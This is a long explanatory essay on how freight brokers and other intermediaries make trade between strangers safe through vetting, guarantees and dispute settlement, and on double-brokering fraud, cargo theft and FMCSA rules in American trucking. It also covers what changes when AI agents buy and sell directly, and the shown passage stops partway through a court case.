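# How intermediaries make trade between strangers safe, and what replaces them when AI agents trade

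## What a broker does besides finding a match

An intermediary is a person or company that stands between two trading parties. Freight brokers, estate agents, online marketplaces, card networks and banks are all intermediaries, and a large share of trade runs through them. *Middlemen in Search Equilibrium* (Gong, Qiao and Wright, 2026), a survey of the economic theory, puts retail, wholesale, finance and some related services at 35% of United States GDP in 2025, up from 25% in 1993.

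Intermediaries are best known for matching buyers and sellers who would otherwise not have met. Most also make it reasonably safe for strangers to deal with each other. They check who the parties are, keep track of how they have behaved, hold payments, cover losses and settle disputes. AI agents have begun to buy, sell and hire on people's behalf, sometimes without an intermediary, so it is useful to know what these safety services consist of, what they cost, and who pays when nobody provides them.

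### What the margin on a truckload pays for

American road freight is a simple example of these services. Suppose a food company in Ohio (the shipper) needs to send a trailer of canned tomatoes to Texas. It owns no long-haul trucks, so it calls a broker, a firm that arranges transport but doesn't do the driving. The broker quotes one price, finds a trucking company (the carrier) willing to do the job for less, and keeps the difference. Triumph's *Truckload Market Intelligence Report January 2026* (2026) put the median difference that month at $165 a load, or 13% of what the shipper paid. Brokers lost money on 11% to 14% of loads. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, reported a margin of 14.6% on its North American surface freight in the last quarter of 2025.

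Part of the $165 pays for search. Truckers are numerous and mostly small, and few food companies could keep track of them. C.H. Robinson has more than 450,000 transport providers on its platform, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and carriers with fewer than 100 trucks hauled about 72% of its truckloads. Another part pays for vetting, or checking who a party is and whether it is fit to trade. C.H. Robinson confirms that each American carrier has a licence, insurance and federal authority to haul freight when the carrier signs a contract, and then keeps checking through an outside monitoring service. While the truck is on the road, the broker keeps in touch with the carrier to track the load.

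A broker also protects the carrier from late payment or nonpayment by the shipper, because the carrier's contract is with the broker, which owes it prompt payment either way. A carrier that needs money sooner can get up to 60% in cash when it picks up the load, and the rest soon after delivery in exchange for a discount. In effect, the broker is lending against an invoice that the shipper has not yet paid.

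If the tomatoes arrive crushed, the food company calls the broker. Where C.H. Robinson has agreed to pay damage claims, it seeks reimbursement from the carrier, and its contracts let it withhold money from a carrier to satisfy earlier claims. If the carrier has disappeared with the freight, a broker that promised to pay bears the loss. At a gross margin of $165 a load, losing a $50,000 cargo would wipe out the margin on about 300 other loads.

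Most of the margin goes to running the business. In 2025 C.H. Robinson had $2.73 billion left after paying carriers and produce suppliers. It spent about 71% of that on operating expenses, leaving $795 million in operating income.

Almost none of this appears on the bill. C.H. Robinson prices its work for the "totality of services", so the shipper and the carrier each see only their own price, not the difference between them. Many truckers resent this. In a 2024 poll cited in Overdrive's *Brokers making a killing on record-high spot rates?*, 73% of the trucking magazine's respondents wanted regulators to enforce rules that would show carriers the broker's margin. Brokers report average margins of 13% to 15%, but among the few individual loads whose margins became public, one had a margin of 44% and another almost 80%. Such cases are a poor sample, and Triumph's median is at the bottom of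 the range that brokers report, but a carrier has no way to know whether the margin on its own load is typical or far higher.

Shippers also can't see when vetting has worked. If a broker turns away a carrier that would have stolen the tomatoes, the food company cannot tell that load from one that was never in danger. Shippers therefore notice vetting mainly when it fails, and in years without problems 13% can look like a lot to pay for a phone call. Brokers could charge for their services separately. In its Managed Solutions business, C.H. Robinson often acts as the shipper's agent and collects a fee, while the carrier typically contracts directly with the shipper. C.H. Robinson also usually charges separately for cargo insurance.

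### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Strangers are risky to deal with because of hidden quality and hidden conduct. Hidden quality is a fact that one side knows and the other cannot see before the deal, such as a carrier's lapsed insurance. Hidden conduct is what one side does out of sight after the two have agreed. Even a qualified carrier may leave the trailer unlocked overnight, or pass the load to another trucker without permission, which is called double brokering. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively.

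*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how far hidden quality can damage a market. Suppose car quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will pay no more than the average car on offer is worth to them. At a price of 1, owners keep any car better than 1, so the cars on offer have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, so the average quality falls to 0.375 and the cars are worth only 0.56 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold, and the average loss is half a unit of value per car.

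Akerlof argued that cheats do harm beyond what they take from their victims, because they also drive away honest business. This lost trade helps explain why merchants exist, since someone who can identify good cars and guarantee them can earn up to the full difference between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counter uncertainty about quality, and warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power.

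### A small model

In a simple model of the problem, a buyer values honest performance at *v*, pays a price *p* in advance, and meets an honest seller with probability *q*. A dishonest seller takes the money and delivers nothing. The buyer gains *qv* − *p* on average, so the buyer trades only if *qv* ≥ *p*.

Suppose the goods are worth *v* = 120 to the buyer, the price is *p* = 100, and the probability that a seller is honest is *q* = 0.8. The buyer's expected gain is 0.8 × 120 − 100 = −4, so a sensible buyer doesn't buy. The four sellers in five who are honest lose the sale, although each would have delivered something worth 20 more than its price. Trading makes sense for the buyer only once *q* reaches 100/120, or about 0.83.

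Now suppose somebody vets the sellers at a cost of 3 a trade and weeds out enough cheats to raise *q* to 0.95. The buyer's expected gain becomes 0.95 × 120 − 100 − 3 = 11, so the trade goes ahead. The buyer would break even if vetting cost 14.

A guarantee without vetting does much less. Suppose a guarantor vets nobody but refunds the full 100 whenever a seller cheats. One trade in five ends in a refund, so the guarantor must charge 0.2 × 100 = 20 to break even. The buyer's average gain is then 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 − 100 − 20 = −4, the same as with no guarantee. Sellers cheat just as often and keep the same money, and the buyer now bears the loss through the fee.

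A guarantee creates value when it gives the guarantor a reason to vet. Without vetting, a guarantor that has promised refunds expects to pay out 20 a trade. Spending 3 on vetting cuts expected refunds to 5 and its total cost to 8, so it saves 12 by vetting, even if nobody is watching. If it charges 10, it earns 2 and the buyer comes out 9 ahead. Their combined gain is the same 11 as before, but the buyer no longer has to take the vetting on faith.

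The other source of value is spreading risk. If *q* rises to 0.9, the trade is worth 8 on average without a guarantee, but the buyer ends up either 20 ahead or 100 behind. A small firm that could not survive the loss will refuse. A guarantee at its fair price of 10 keeps the average at 8 and leaves the buyer either 10 ahead or 10 behind. A guarantor covering thousands of such trades can easily absorb individual refunds, provided the frauds do not all happen at once.

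The model treats *q* as a fixed trait of the sellers, which suits hidden quality better than hidden conduct. But the terms of a trade can raise or lower *q*. Sellers who have already been paid are more tempted to cut corners, and buyers guaranteed a full refund may stop being careful about whom they deal with.

### Why a middleman can vet cheaply, and why anyone believes it

A broker can vet carriers for 3 a trade because it spreads the cost over many loads. Suppose a proper check of a carrier costs 60. A shipper that will use the carrier once cannot justify the expense, but a broker that gives the same carrier twenty loads spends 3 on each. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) shows that, in a fairly general bargaining model with hidden quality, a middleman can leave the market as a whole better off in every equilibrium.

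A middleman's expertise can also lower the quality of goods. In the model in Biglaiser and Li's *Middlemen* (2018), quality depends on the seller's effort, and the seller makes the least effort when the middleman's judgement is perfect. Gong and colleagues explain that a buyer who meets the seller directly infers that the middleman has already turned the goods down, and so refuses them. The middleman is then the seller's only possible customer and can dictate the price, so the seller no longer gains from making an effort.

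A second theory, developed to explain banks, treats the middleman as a delegated monitor. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) gives a simple version of this theory, which dates from 1984. A firm wants to borrow $1 million from 10,000 people with $100 each. Monitoring the firm costs $200, twice what any one lender has at stake, and would cost $2 million if every lender did it. Yet monitoring is worth $200,000 to the lenders together, because a lender who can see that the firm has had a bad year can accept a reduced payment instead of shutting it down. One bank can monitor the firm on behalf of all the lenders.

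The lenders then have to trust the bank, since they cannot see whether it did the monitoring. Diamond calls the cost of securing that trust the delegation cost, *D*. If monitoring costs *K* and saves *S*, and there are *m* lenders, delegation is worthwhile when *K* + *D* exceeds neither *S* nor *m* × *K*. In Diamond's model, the bank keeps *D* low by lending to many borrowers and owing its depositors a fixed sum, which it must pay or fail. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in its background to that year's economics prize, called this "an entirely new approach to understanding banks". A freight broker is in a similar position, since it checks a carrier once for many shippers, who cannot watch it do so.

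Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the value of its name could keep a firm honest even without courts. Suppose customers pay a premium that leaves an honest firm with a profit of π each period, and that cheating once yields a one-time gain of *G* but drives every customer away. At an interest rate *r*, the profits from staying honest are worth π/*r* and the gain from cheating is worth *G*/(1 + *r*). Honesty is more profitable as long as *G* is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times π, or 21 times one period's profit at 5% interest.

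If competition drives the price down to cost, π is zero and every firm cheats. Some margin above cost is therefore part of what makes a promise credible, and a shipper who bargains away a broker's margin also weakens the broker's reason to behave honestly. The argument requires two strong assumptions, which Klein and Leffler state: customers tell each other at once about any cheating, and a cheat cannot return to the trade under a new name.

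A broker that trades every day has more future business at stake than a one-truck carrier that may never deal with the same shipper again, so the broker's reputation can help the shipper trust the carrier. Biglaiser and Friedman (1994), in *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality*, found conditions under which goods are sold through a middleman, even though this may add to selling costs, because the middleman's presence keeps producers from cutting quality.

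There is some evidence from used cars, Akerlof's own example, that a market can be worse off without middlemen even when they take a large cut. Li, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets*, found that dealers take more of the gain from each sale than private sellers do. But in simulations of policies that reduced the dealers' advantages, search became harder and total welfare fell.

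### The five trust functions

A trust function is a service by which an intermediary makes a trade between strangers safer. Search is outside the definition, since finding a carrier does nothing to make the carrier honest. The rest of the broker's work, and that of marketplaces and card networks, falls under five headings:

- Vetting is checking who a party is and whether it is fit to trade, before the trade.
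- Reputation is a shared record of past conduct that later trading partners can consult. C.H. Robinson keeps a version for its own use, a service score that helps it choose among carriers.
- Escrow is an arrangement in which a third party, or a program, holds the payment until agreed conditions are met.
- Loss absorption is an intermediary's payment, from its own funds or a pool, of a loss that someone else's fraud or error caused.
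- Dispute settlement is deciding what happened and who owes what, when the parties disagree.

Freight brokers perform some of these functions more fully than others. A broker like C.H. Robinson owes the carrier directly, which protects the carrier if the shipper fails to pay, and it can withhold payment from a carrier with unsettled claims. It does not hold the shipper's money in escrow.

The functions also support each other. In the model, the guarantor vetted because it had to pay for losses. A record of past conduct makes the next check easier, and escrow and refunds both require somebody to decide whether the seller performed. American brokers have had a further reason to vet since May 2026, when the Supreme Court let injured people sue them for negligently choosing a carrier (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, 2026).

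### AI agents that trade

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying, selling or hiring. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, a word that lawyers and economists also use for the client of a human agent. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as taking a goal in everyday language and working out its own steps towards it, unlike ordinary software such as a search engine, which fetches information and leaves the reasoning to the user.

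Suppose the Ohio food company tells an AI agent to get the tomatoes to Texas by Friday for no more than $1,300. The agent turns this instruction into requirements, looks for carriers, asks several for quotes and bargains over the price. If the company has given it access to an account, it can also book the truck and pay. A carrier can run its own agent to answer such requests. An agent can hire help in much the same way, commissioning a freelancer or another AI agent to do part of a large task.

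The agent may belong to the buyer or to the marketplace. Shahidi and colleagues call a marketplace's own agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes customers borrow at a bowling alley. Such an agent is convenient and has good access to the marketplace's data, but it may steer the customer towards whatever suits the marketplace. An agent the buyer brings has fewer conflicts of interest and can compare several marketplaces, though any of them may restrict its access.

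Intermediaries use AI agents too. C.H. Robinson has more than 30, which do clerical work such as quoting prices, processing orders and setting appointments. The firm itself still owes the carrier its money and takes the shipper's complaints when freight arrives damaged. If the food company's agent books a truck directly with the carrier's agent, no broker is there to do these things unless somebody arranges for one.

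Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make searching, bargaining and monitoring so easy that the premium for human intermediation falls. Some people go further and expect middlemen to become unnecessary. In the model, easier search may lower *p*, but *q* stays at 0.8 unless someone does the vetting.

AI agents also bring hidden conduct of their own. A principal can never spell out every preference, and the agent may misread the ones it is given, so the food company cannot be sure what its software will agree to. The carrier, which has a booking from a program, needs to know who will pay.

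## How double brokering works in American trucking

Truckers already have trouble knowing who will pay them, even in deals between humans. Double brokering is often a way to keep the payment for a load that somebody else hauls. The trucker who hauled it discovers the fraud when the invoice goes unpaid. Brokers vet the carriers they hire but still miss the fraud.

### One load, step by step

Carriers and brokers that move freight between states must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). Each carrier has a USDOT number, and many also have an MC number, which identifies their authority to operate as a carrier or broker. FMCSA's website lists each carrier's number, address, phone number and safety record, so anyone can look up a carrier before hiring it.

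A thief can use the same website to decide whom to impersonate. Pugh (2025), in *Testimony of Lewie Pugh*, told a Senate subcommittee that fraudsters pick carriers whose safety records will appeal to brokers. Pugh spoke for the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents about 150,000 small truckers. Some of its members have had offers of $2,000 to $40,000 for their registration numbers, depending on the carrier's age and safety record. Selling a number is not in itself illegal.

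A thief can also hijack an existing registration instead of paying for one. *Statement of Adam Blanchard* (2025), given at the same hearing, describes emails that trick carriers into giving up their FMCSA login details. The thief can then replace the contact details on the federal record, so even a careful broker who calls the official number reaches the thief.

The fraudster then looks for freight on a load board, a website where brokers advertise loads that need a truck. The broker looks up the carrier's number, finds active operating authority, valid insurance and a clean safety record, and sends a contract. The fraudster signs it in the carrier's name but has no truck to haul the load.

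Next, the fraudster poses as a broker and offers the load to a real trucker. The trucker picks up the freight, delivers it and sends the signed delivery papers to the fraudster. The fraudster forwards them to the real broker as proof of its own work, collects the payment and disappears. Pugh said that real brokers may not know about the fraud, although some fake carriers work with dishonest brokers.

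### Where the money goes

Suppose the Ohio food company pays its broker $2,000 to get the tomatoes to Texas. The broker mistakes an impostor for a carrier, hires it for $1,700, and expects to keep $300. The impostor promises a real trucker $1,900. The table shows how much each party gains or pays, before the trucker's running costs.

| | Honest load | Trucker goes unpaid | Broker pays the trucker too |
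|---|---|---|---|
| Food company | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Broker | +$300 | +$300 | −$1,600 |
| Impostor | none involved | +$1,700 | +$1,700 |
| Trucker | +$1,700 | $0 | +$1,900 |

The impostor does not intend to pay, so it can promise $1,900 for a load that pays $1,700 and outbid honest brokers for a truck. A trucker comparing offers on a load board has good reason to choose the fraudulent one. Akerlof described used-car buyers who could not tell good cars from bad. Truckers are sellers with a similar problem, since they cannot tell which buyers will pay. Pugh said that low freight rates and a surplus of trucks had made carriers easier to fool.

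If the trucker goes unpaid, the broker still earns its $300, because the tomatoes have arrived and the food company is satisfied. The trucker bears the whole loss, including fuel, tolls and wear on the truck. In the first section's model, a guarantor had a reason to vet because each fraud cost it a refund. A broker that lets in a double broker may lose nothing, so it has much less reason to vet.

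If the broker decides to pay the trucker as well, it takes in $2,000 and pays out $3,600. The $1,600 loss equals the margin on more than five honest loads at $300 each, or nearly ten at the $165 median that Triumph reported. A broker may pay to avoid a dispute with a customer or to get its freight back, since a trucker who discovers the fraud in transit may refuse to deliver until somebody pays, which truckers call hostage freight.

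At $1,700 a load, an impostor recovers the cost of a $2,000 registration after two loads and the cost of a $40,000 one after 24. Early payment, such as C.H. Robinson offers to carriers short of cash, would help the impostor collect before the trucker has any reason to complain.

### Who owes the trucker, and whose bond pays

The trucker has a claim for $1,900 against the impostor, who promised to pay it. The broker can demand its $1,700 back from the impostor, who broke their contract by passing on the load. Both claims are usually worthless, because the impostor used a false name and may live abroad.

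The trucker can also ask the real broker or the food company for the money, but neither knowingly hired the trucker, and both have already paid once. A lawsuit could easily cost more than $1,900. The carrier whose name the impostor used signed nothing, but Pugh said brokers often try to hold such carriers responsible.

Federal law requires every broker to post a bond, a guarantee that pays victims if the broker defaults. The current rule, eCFR's *Property broker surety bond or trust fund*, sets the amount at $75,000 and lets shippers and carriers collect if the broker "fails to carry out its contracts, agreements, or arrangements" for transport. On that wording, the trucker cannot collect from the real broker's bond, because that broker paid the party it hired. If the impostor posed as some other broker, the trucker cannot collect from that broker's bond either, because the impostor made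 the promise. The rule does not require carriers to post a bond, so the trucker can collect only if the party that cheated it was a registered broker with its own bond.

Even then, the money may not go far. Under the rules in force since January 16, 2026, a surety, the company that guarantees the bond, gives the broker seven business days to answer a claim. If the claim is valid and would take the bond below $75,000, the surety must tell FMCSA within two business days. FMCSA then notifies the broker, which has seven business days to top up the bond, settle the claims with other money or show that there has been a mistake. Otherwise FMCSA suspends its registration. (FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility Rule Overview and Compliance Requirements* mentions seven calendar days, but the regulation itself specifies business days.)

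These steps can take 16 business days, not counting FMCSA's own time. A fraudulent broker that booked ten loads a day at $1,900 and paid nobody would owe another $304,000 in that time. If claims total $300,000 and the surety divides the $75,000 bond in proportion, each claimant gets 25 cents on the dollar, so a trucker owed $1,900 receives $475. The real total could be higher, since truckers do not file claims until their invoices are overdue.

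When a broker fails, a single carrier's claim can exceed the broker's bond. Overdrive's *Double-brokering and freight fraud* (2026) describes a broker called ITS that owed the carrier Illyrian Trans $85,000, more than the bond, for 62 undisputed loads. After a hacker deceived ITS and it lost track of a load of tires, it tried to "offset" the loss against that debt.

Before 2026, weaker rules let brokers keep booking freight while claims against them piled up, and Pugh complained that truckers often had to settle for a fraction of what they were owed. The new rules require sureties and trustees to report shortfalls, and FMCSA can impose a three-year ban on those that break the rules. A broker that uses a trust fund instead of a surety bond can now fund it only with cash, Treasury bonds or letters of credit from insured banks. After a broker fails, claimants have 60 days to file their claims.

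The bond is still $75,000, however, according to both the regulation as of July 14, 2026 and FMCSA's own page, though several websites give a higher figure. A new broker can get one for far less. FreightWaves' *Freight Fraud and Cargo Theft*, an opinion column from 2025, estimated that setting up as a broker would cost about $1,500, including $1,000 down on the bond.

### Frauds that resemble double brokering

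Sometimes the firm that passes on a load is a real trucking company that has accepted more freight than its trucks can carry. It gives the extra load to another trucker without telling the broker, and may pay that trucker in full. Nothing is stolen, but the broker never vetted the trucker carrying the load. The broker doesn't know whether that trucker has insurance, and may face a lawsuit if there is a crash.

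In other cases a thief takes a broker's identity. Blanchard runs both a trucking company and a brokerage, Tanager Logistics, in San Antonio. According to Blanchard, thieves booked a load from Tanager on behalf of a trucking company, then posed as Tanager to assign that load and others to truckers. Truckers called the real Tanager demanding payment for loads it had never arranged. The thieves also diverted truckloads of Red Bull to warehouses in California. About a year later, FMCSA's public database still listed two companies called Tanager Logistics LLC, one of which was the impostor.

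In a fictitious pickup, a thief impersonates a carrier to steal the cargo itself. *Cargo Theft's New Playbook* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that a conspirator broke into a carrier's email account and used it to book 33,750 pounds of frozen snow crab, worth about $325,000. The defendant then allegedly collected the crab from a warehouse in Massachusetts and drove it to a grocery business in Queens instead of to the customer in Florida. No innocent trucker hauled the load. The cargo's owner or its insurer bore the loss, and the carrier whose email account was used had to explain what had happened.

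Thieves can also use an honest trucker to steal cargo. They double broker a load, wait until the truck is on the road and then send the driver a new delivery address, often with an offer of extra pay for the added miles. At the new address, they move the freight to another truck. The trucker loses its pay and may also be liable for the cargo.

People in the industry use the term "double brokering" inconsistently. Pugh used it for schemes that cheat truckers of their pay, while Blanchard's definition of double brokering fraud centred on cargo theft. Anyone comparing statistics needs to check which loss each one measures.

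### How much money is involved

The best-known figures measure stolen cargo. CargoNet, the data company Verisk's theft-reporting service, recorded 2,646 confirmed thefts in the United States and Canada in 2025, up 18% from the year before. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) put the losses at nearly $725 million, up 60%. That estimate equals the number of thefts multiplied by an average value of $273,990, and is not a sum of audited losses. The average rose by 36%, so more valuable loads explain more of the increase than extra thefts do.

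A few big thefts can therefore change total losses a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, recorded incidents fell 26% from a year earlier, but estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, partly because of several multimillion-dollar thefts, according to Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026). Losses for the first nine months of the year reached $718.9 million, up 39%.

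Fictitious pickups made up 25% of third-quarter incidents, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). But incidents of all kinds fell by a third, to 547, so the number of fictitious pickups probably fell from about 147 to about 137.

Two notices that Verisk issued in June 2026 are hard to reconcile. Verisk (2026) estimated losses of $131.6 million for January to March, but two weeks later it gave a figure of "more than $121 million" for January to May. Perhaps the second figure covered only some of the thefts.

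CargoNet relies on voluntary reports from companies and police forces, and many victims don't report thefts. Some worry about their reputation or insurance premiums, and others have lost less than their deductible. Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026), which covers a Transportation Department report to Congress, relays a warning that true losses may be 10 to 15 times higher. That would be roughly $7 billion to $11 billion. Blanchard cited an estimate of $15 billion to $35 billion, which the FBI and an insurers' crime bureau have used. Both ranges depend on guesses about unreported thefts, and they do not overlap.

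Strategic theft, meaning theft by deception, has grown quickly from a small base. Lockridge reports that it rose 1,475% between 2022 and 2024, while all cargo theft rose 93%. Lockridge also quotes Scott Cornell, a veteran theft investigator, who said that strategic theft had grown from less than 5% of the total to about a third. These figures are consistent, since a category that grows nearly sixteenfold while the total almost doubles would go from about 4% of the total to about a third. Most thieves still break into trailers or drive off with them, and Commercial Carrier Journal puts such thefts at more than two-thirds of cases.

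Totals of stolen goods don't measure what double brokering costs truckers, because a load of tomatoes that arrives safely isn't counted even if the trucker never gets paid. The Transportation Intermediaries Association, the brokers' main trade group, has estimated that cargo theft and freight fraud cost the industry about $1 billion a year and rose by 600% over five months between 2022 and 2023. Pugh cited both figures, but neither separates truckers' unpaid fees from the value of stolen cargo.

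*How New FMCSA Rules Are Helping Motor Carriers Stand Out* (Spinelli, 2025) reports that the same association's survey put the average cost of fraud at about $400,000 per company and $40,000 per load. The per-load figure is about 21 times the $1,900 freight bill in the worked example, so the survey evidently includes stolen cargo and the cost of dealing with it. Companies that have suffered from fraud also have more reason to answer such a survey. Lockridge cites an American Transportation Research Institute study that found an average annual theft loss of $520,000 per carrier. That average can't describe a typical trucking company, because across just 100,000 carriers it would come to $52 billion, well above the highest national estimate.

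Complaints to FMCSA would be a more direct way to count unpaid truckers, but its complaint database has been unreliable. Pugh gave no total in his testimony and said that truckers often receive no useful reply, which discourages them from filing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that FMCSA lacked sufficient controls to ensure staff followed its policy for reviewing complaints. According to *Freight Fraud*, a contributed opinion piece in FreightWaves, the database has since begun accepting fraud complaints against brokers. At the start of 2026, Overdrive was still surveying its readers to establish a baseline.

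### Why the fraud became cheap

Cargo thieves used to have to go where the freight was. Most belonged to small local crews, and investigators sometimes recognised them on security footage. Today someone overseas can book a load, resell it and collect the payment without seeing a truck. Cornell dates this change to between 2020 and 2022.

Load boards bring together truckers and brokers who don't know each other. Pugh said that shippers have become less willing to deal directly with small carriers, so owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, increasingly rely on the boards. The companies that run the boards use data to keep out truckers they suspect, but Pugh complained that they do little about dishonest brokers. Blanchard said that the shift away from dealing in person has made it normal to do business with unknown companies and drivers.

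Email makes impersonation easy. In one case Pugh described, a thief changed one letter in a carrier's email address, supplied a new phone number and took a load from a broker who trusted the real company. Other thieves register web addresses that add a few letters to a real company's name. Cornell described emails that appear to come from a load board and ask users to reset their passwords because of recent thefts. A link in the email leads to a copy of the board's website, which captures the password.

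A fraudster can profit even if brokers catch nearly every attempt, because each attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose one email in a thousand leads to a $1,700 payment. Each email is then worth $1.70 on average, far more than it costs to send. AI makes convincing messages even cheaper to produce, and a FreightWaves contributor warned that it can also produce insurance certificates and delivery papers without the errors that used to expose forgeries.

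Brokers also take on new carriers remotely, using forms and documents that the applicant sends in. Registration data is public, so a stranger can fill in much of the form correctly. Once the load is moving, the thief can also fake the truck's location. Spinelli, whose employer, Descartes, sells fraud-prevention software, described services that generate false tracking data, as well as internet phone numbers that let one person appear to be several drivers.

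The risk of punishment is low. Pugh testified that FMCSA could not impose civil penalties for freight fraud and had to refer cases to the Justice Department, where they tended to stall. Blanchard said federal prosecutors will not consider a cargo theft case unless the losses reach $1.5 million, which would take about six thefts of average 2025 value. He also said a gang that police break up can be operating again within 30 days, while the smaller groups of a decade ago took six or seven months.

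### What FMCSA has changed

In June 2024, FMCSA set up a team to deal with registration fraud. It also stopped issuing account PINs online and now mails them to the physical address on file, so a thief cannot get one with a web request.

Since April 2025, new applicants have had to match a government identity document to a live scan of their face. They must also give a physical business address, not a post office box. Spinelli reports that more than 38,000 people applied between April 7 and June 30 that year. Of these, 88% passed, 7% needed a manual review for reasons such as poor lighting, and 5% gave up partway through.

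The FreightWaves column reported a much sharper effect, with the share of applications that FMCSA approved for publication falling from 60–65% to about 30% after the checks began. The column suggested that the checks might be weeding out fraudsters, or that FMCSA might be slow. Delays at FMCSA seem more likely to explain most of the drop. If the identity check had stopped everyone who failed it or gave up, approvals would have fallen by only about an eighth, not by half.

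The face scan also applied only to new applicants, so a thief who bought an established carrier or broke into its account could avoid the scan. In its outlook for 2026, Verisk noted that many complex thefts depend on buying carriers with a strong history of hauling loads. In late 2025 FMCSA planned to extend the check to existing companies through a new registration system called Motus, and to replace MC numbers with a single USDOT number for each company.

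Some pressure on that market may be working. In the second quarter of 2026, Verisk found that thefts by recently purchased carriers had fallen significantly, especially in California and Texas. Schemes that relied on hijacked email accounts or misdirected shipments continued at a steady rate. As of May 2026, Congress was still considering bills that would add criminal penalties for registration fraud and tighten licensing, according to C.H. Robinson's *Edge Report*.

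### The caller and the record

In the worked example, the broker looked up the carrier and found valid authority, insurance and a good safety record. These records were accurate for the real company, but they were not evidence that the person who sent the email worked there.

A stricter check of the same records would not have helped much. Thieves choose carriers with good records because those carriers pass, so the more weight brokers place on a clean record, the more a stolen one is worth. Pugh reported that older and safer carriers fetch higher prices, which suggests that thieves understand this. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Freight fraud*, warned that a compromised email account may be all a criminal needs to use a reputation that took a carrier years to build.

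Better checks test whether the caller represents the company on the federal record. Cornell advises people to ask how a company with two trucks on its federal profile can haul six loads, or why a carrier offering to collect in North Carolina has been inspected only in the Southwest. A broker can also call the number on the federal record, which works unless the thief has changed it. The FreightWaves column recommended checking drivers' faces and identity documents on a phone before the truck reaches the loading dock, using a product from a company whose founder works with the columnist on an anti-fraud task force. That would catch a driver with false papers, but not a legitimate trucker sent by a fake broker.

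Fraud checks also need to continue after booking. Verisk expected thieves to increasingly target loads already assigned to legitimate carriers, because most controls apply when a broker hires the carrier. A new delivery address emailed mid-trip needs as much scrutiny as the original booking.

Ben Wilkens, a security specialist at a trucking association, told Lockridge that in such thefts the processes had worked "for the wrong people". The broker had checked the paperwork, but nobody had confirmed that the person on the phone represented the company named in it.

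## Vetting: deciding who is allowed to trade

Vetting combines three questions, and a party can pass on one but fail on another. The first is identity, or whether the party is who it says it is. The second is fitness, or whether it can do the work competently and has the money or insurance to cover the losses if it fails. The third is responsibility, or who is held to account if the vetter was careless.

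A broker vetting a carrier needs to check its identity, because a thief may be using a good carrier's name, and its safety, because a genuine carrier may still run trucks with worn brakes. American appeals courts disagreed until May 2026 about whether people hurt by a badly chosen carrier could sue the broker that chose it.

### What brokers and marketplaces check

Before giving a new carrier a load, a careful broker looks up its operating authority, confirms its insurance, reads its safety record and calls the phone number listed in its federal registration. Only the call tests the carrier's identity. The other checks concern its fitness, and they are weaker than they look. Operating authority means only that the government allows the company to haul freight. Insurance can compensate crash victims, but the federal minimum for ordinary freight is $750,000, which one serious crash can exhaust.

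A carrier's safety record is often thin. FMCSA rates a carrier as satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory after reviewing it, and a conditional carrier may keep operating. A significant number of carriers have no rating, according to a brokers' association official quoted in FreightWaves' *Freight brokers pushing truck-fitness bill*. FMCSA also uses data from roadside inspections to decide which of more than 800,000 carriers to investigate, according to a Department of Transportation letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. Overdrive's *Brokers want FMCSA to publish list of 'high risk' motor carriers* (2026) notes that in 2015 Congress barred the agency from publishing the category scores based on this data, so brokers cannot consult them.

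Private vetting platforms sell brokers additional checks on carriers. In Overdrive's *FMCSA, Congress work with 'carrier vetting' industry amid fraud crackdown*, Dale Prax, a longtime critic of FMCSA, complained that they work in isolation from one another. A carrier that one platform has flagged may therefore pass another's checks.

Online marketplaces have a similar job. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act, a US federal law aimed at sales of stolen and counterfeit goods, has set minimum checks for them. It covers third-party sellers with at least 200 sales of new goods and at least $5,000 in revenue on a marketplace within 12 months. The marketplace has ten days to collect a seller's bank details, tax number, contact details and identity or business documents, and ten more to verify them. Sellers must confirm every year that the information is still correct. Those taking in $20,000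 or more a year must generally also show buyers a name, an address and a way to get in touch. Marketplaces must suspend sellers that don't comply.

These rules mostly address identity, so a seller can satisfy them while selling shoddy goods and having no money for refunds. The Act also presumes that details on a valid government tax document are correct, which helps a thief who has somebody else's paperwork. A cheat could split sales among several accounts to keep fewer than 200 in each.

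The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Act gives cheated buyers no right to sue the marketplace. In the Commission's first case, in September 2025, the marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million over allegations of missing disclosures and reporting tools, not careless verification.

### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

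In 2017, a truck hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer while it was stopped on the shoulder of an Illinois highway, and Montgomery lost part of a leg, according to Particle's *Supreme Court Says Freight Brokers Can Be Sued for Negligent Hiring*. The driver who hit him, Yosniel Varela-Mojena, worked for Caribe Transport II, which was hauling a shipment of plastic pots that C.H. Robinson had arranged.

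Caribe was the company it claimed to be, but it had a conditional safety rating when C.H. Robinson hired it, a warning that a broker could have found by looking up the rating. Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* describes documented deficiencies in Caribe's driver qualifications, drivers' working hours, maintenance and crash rate.

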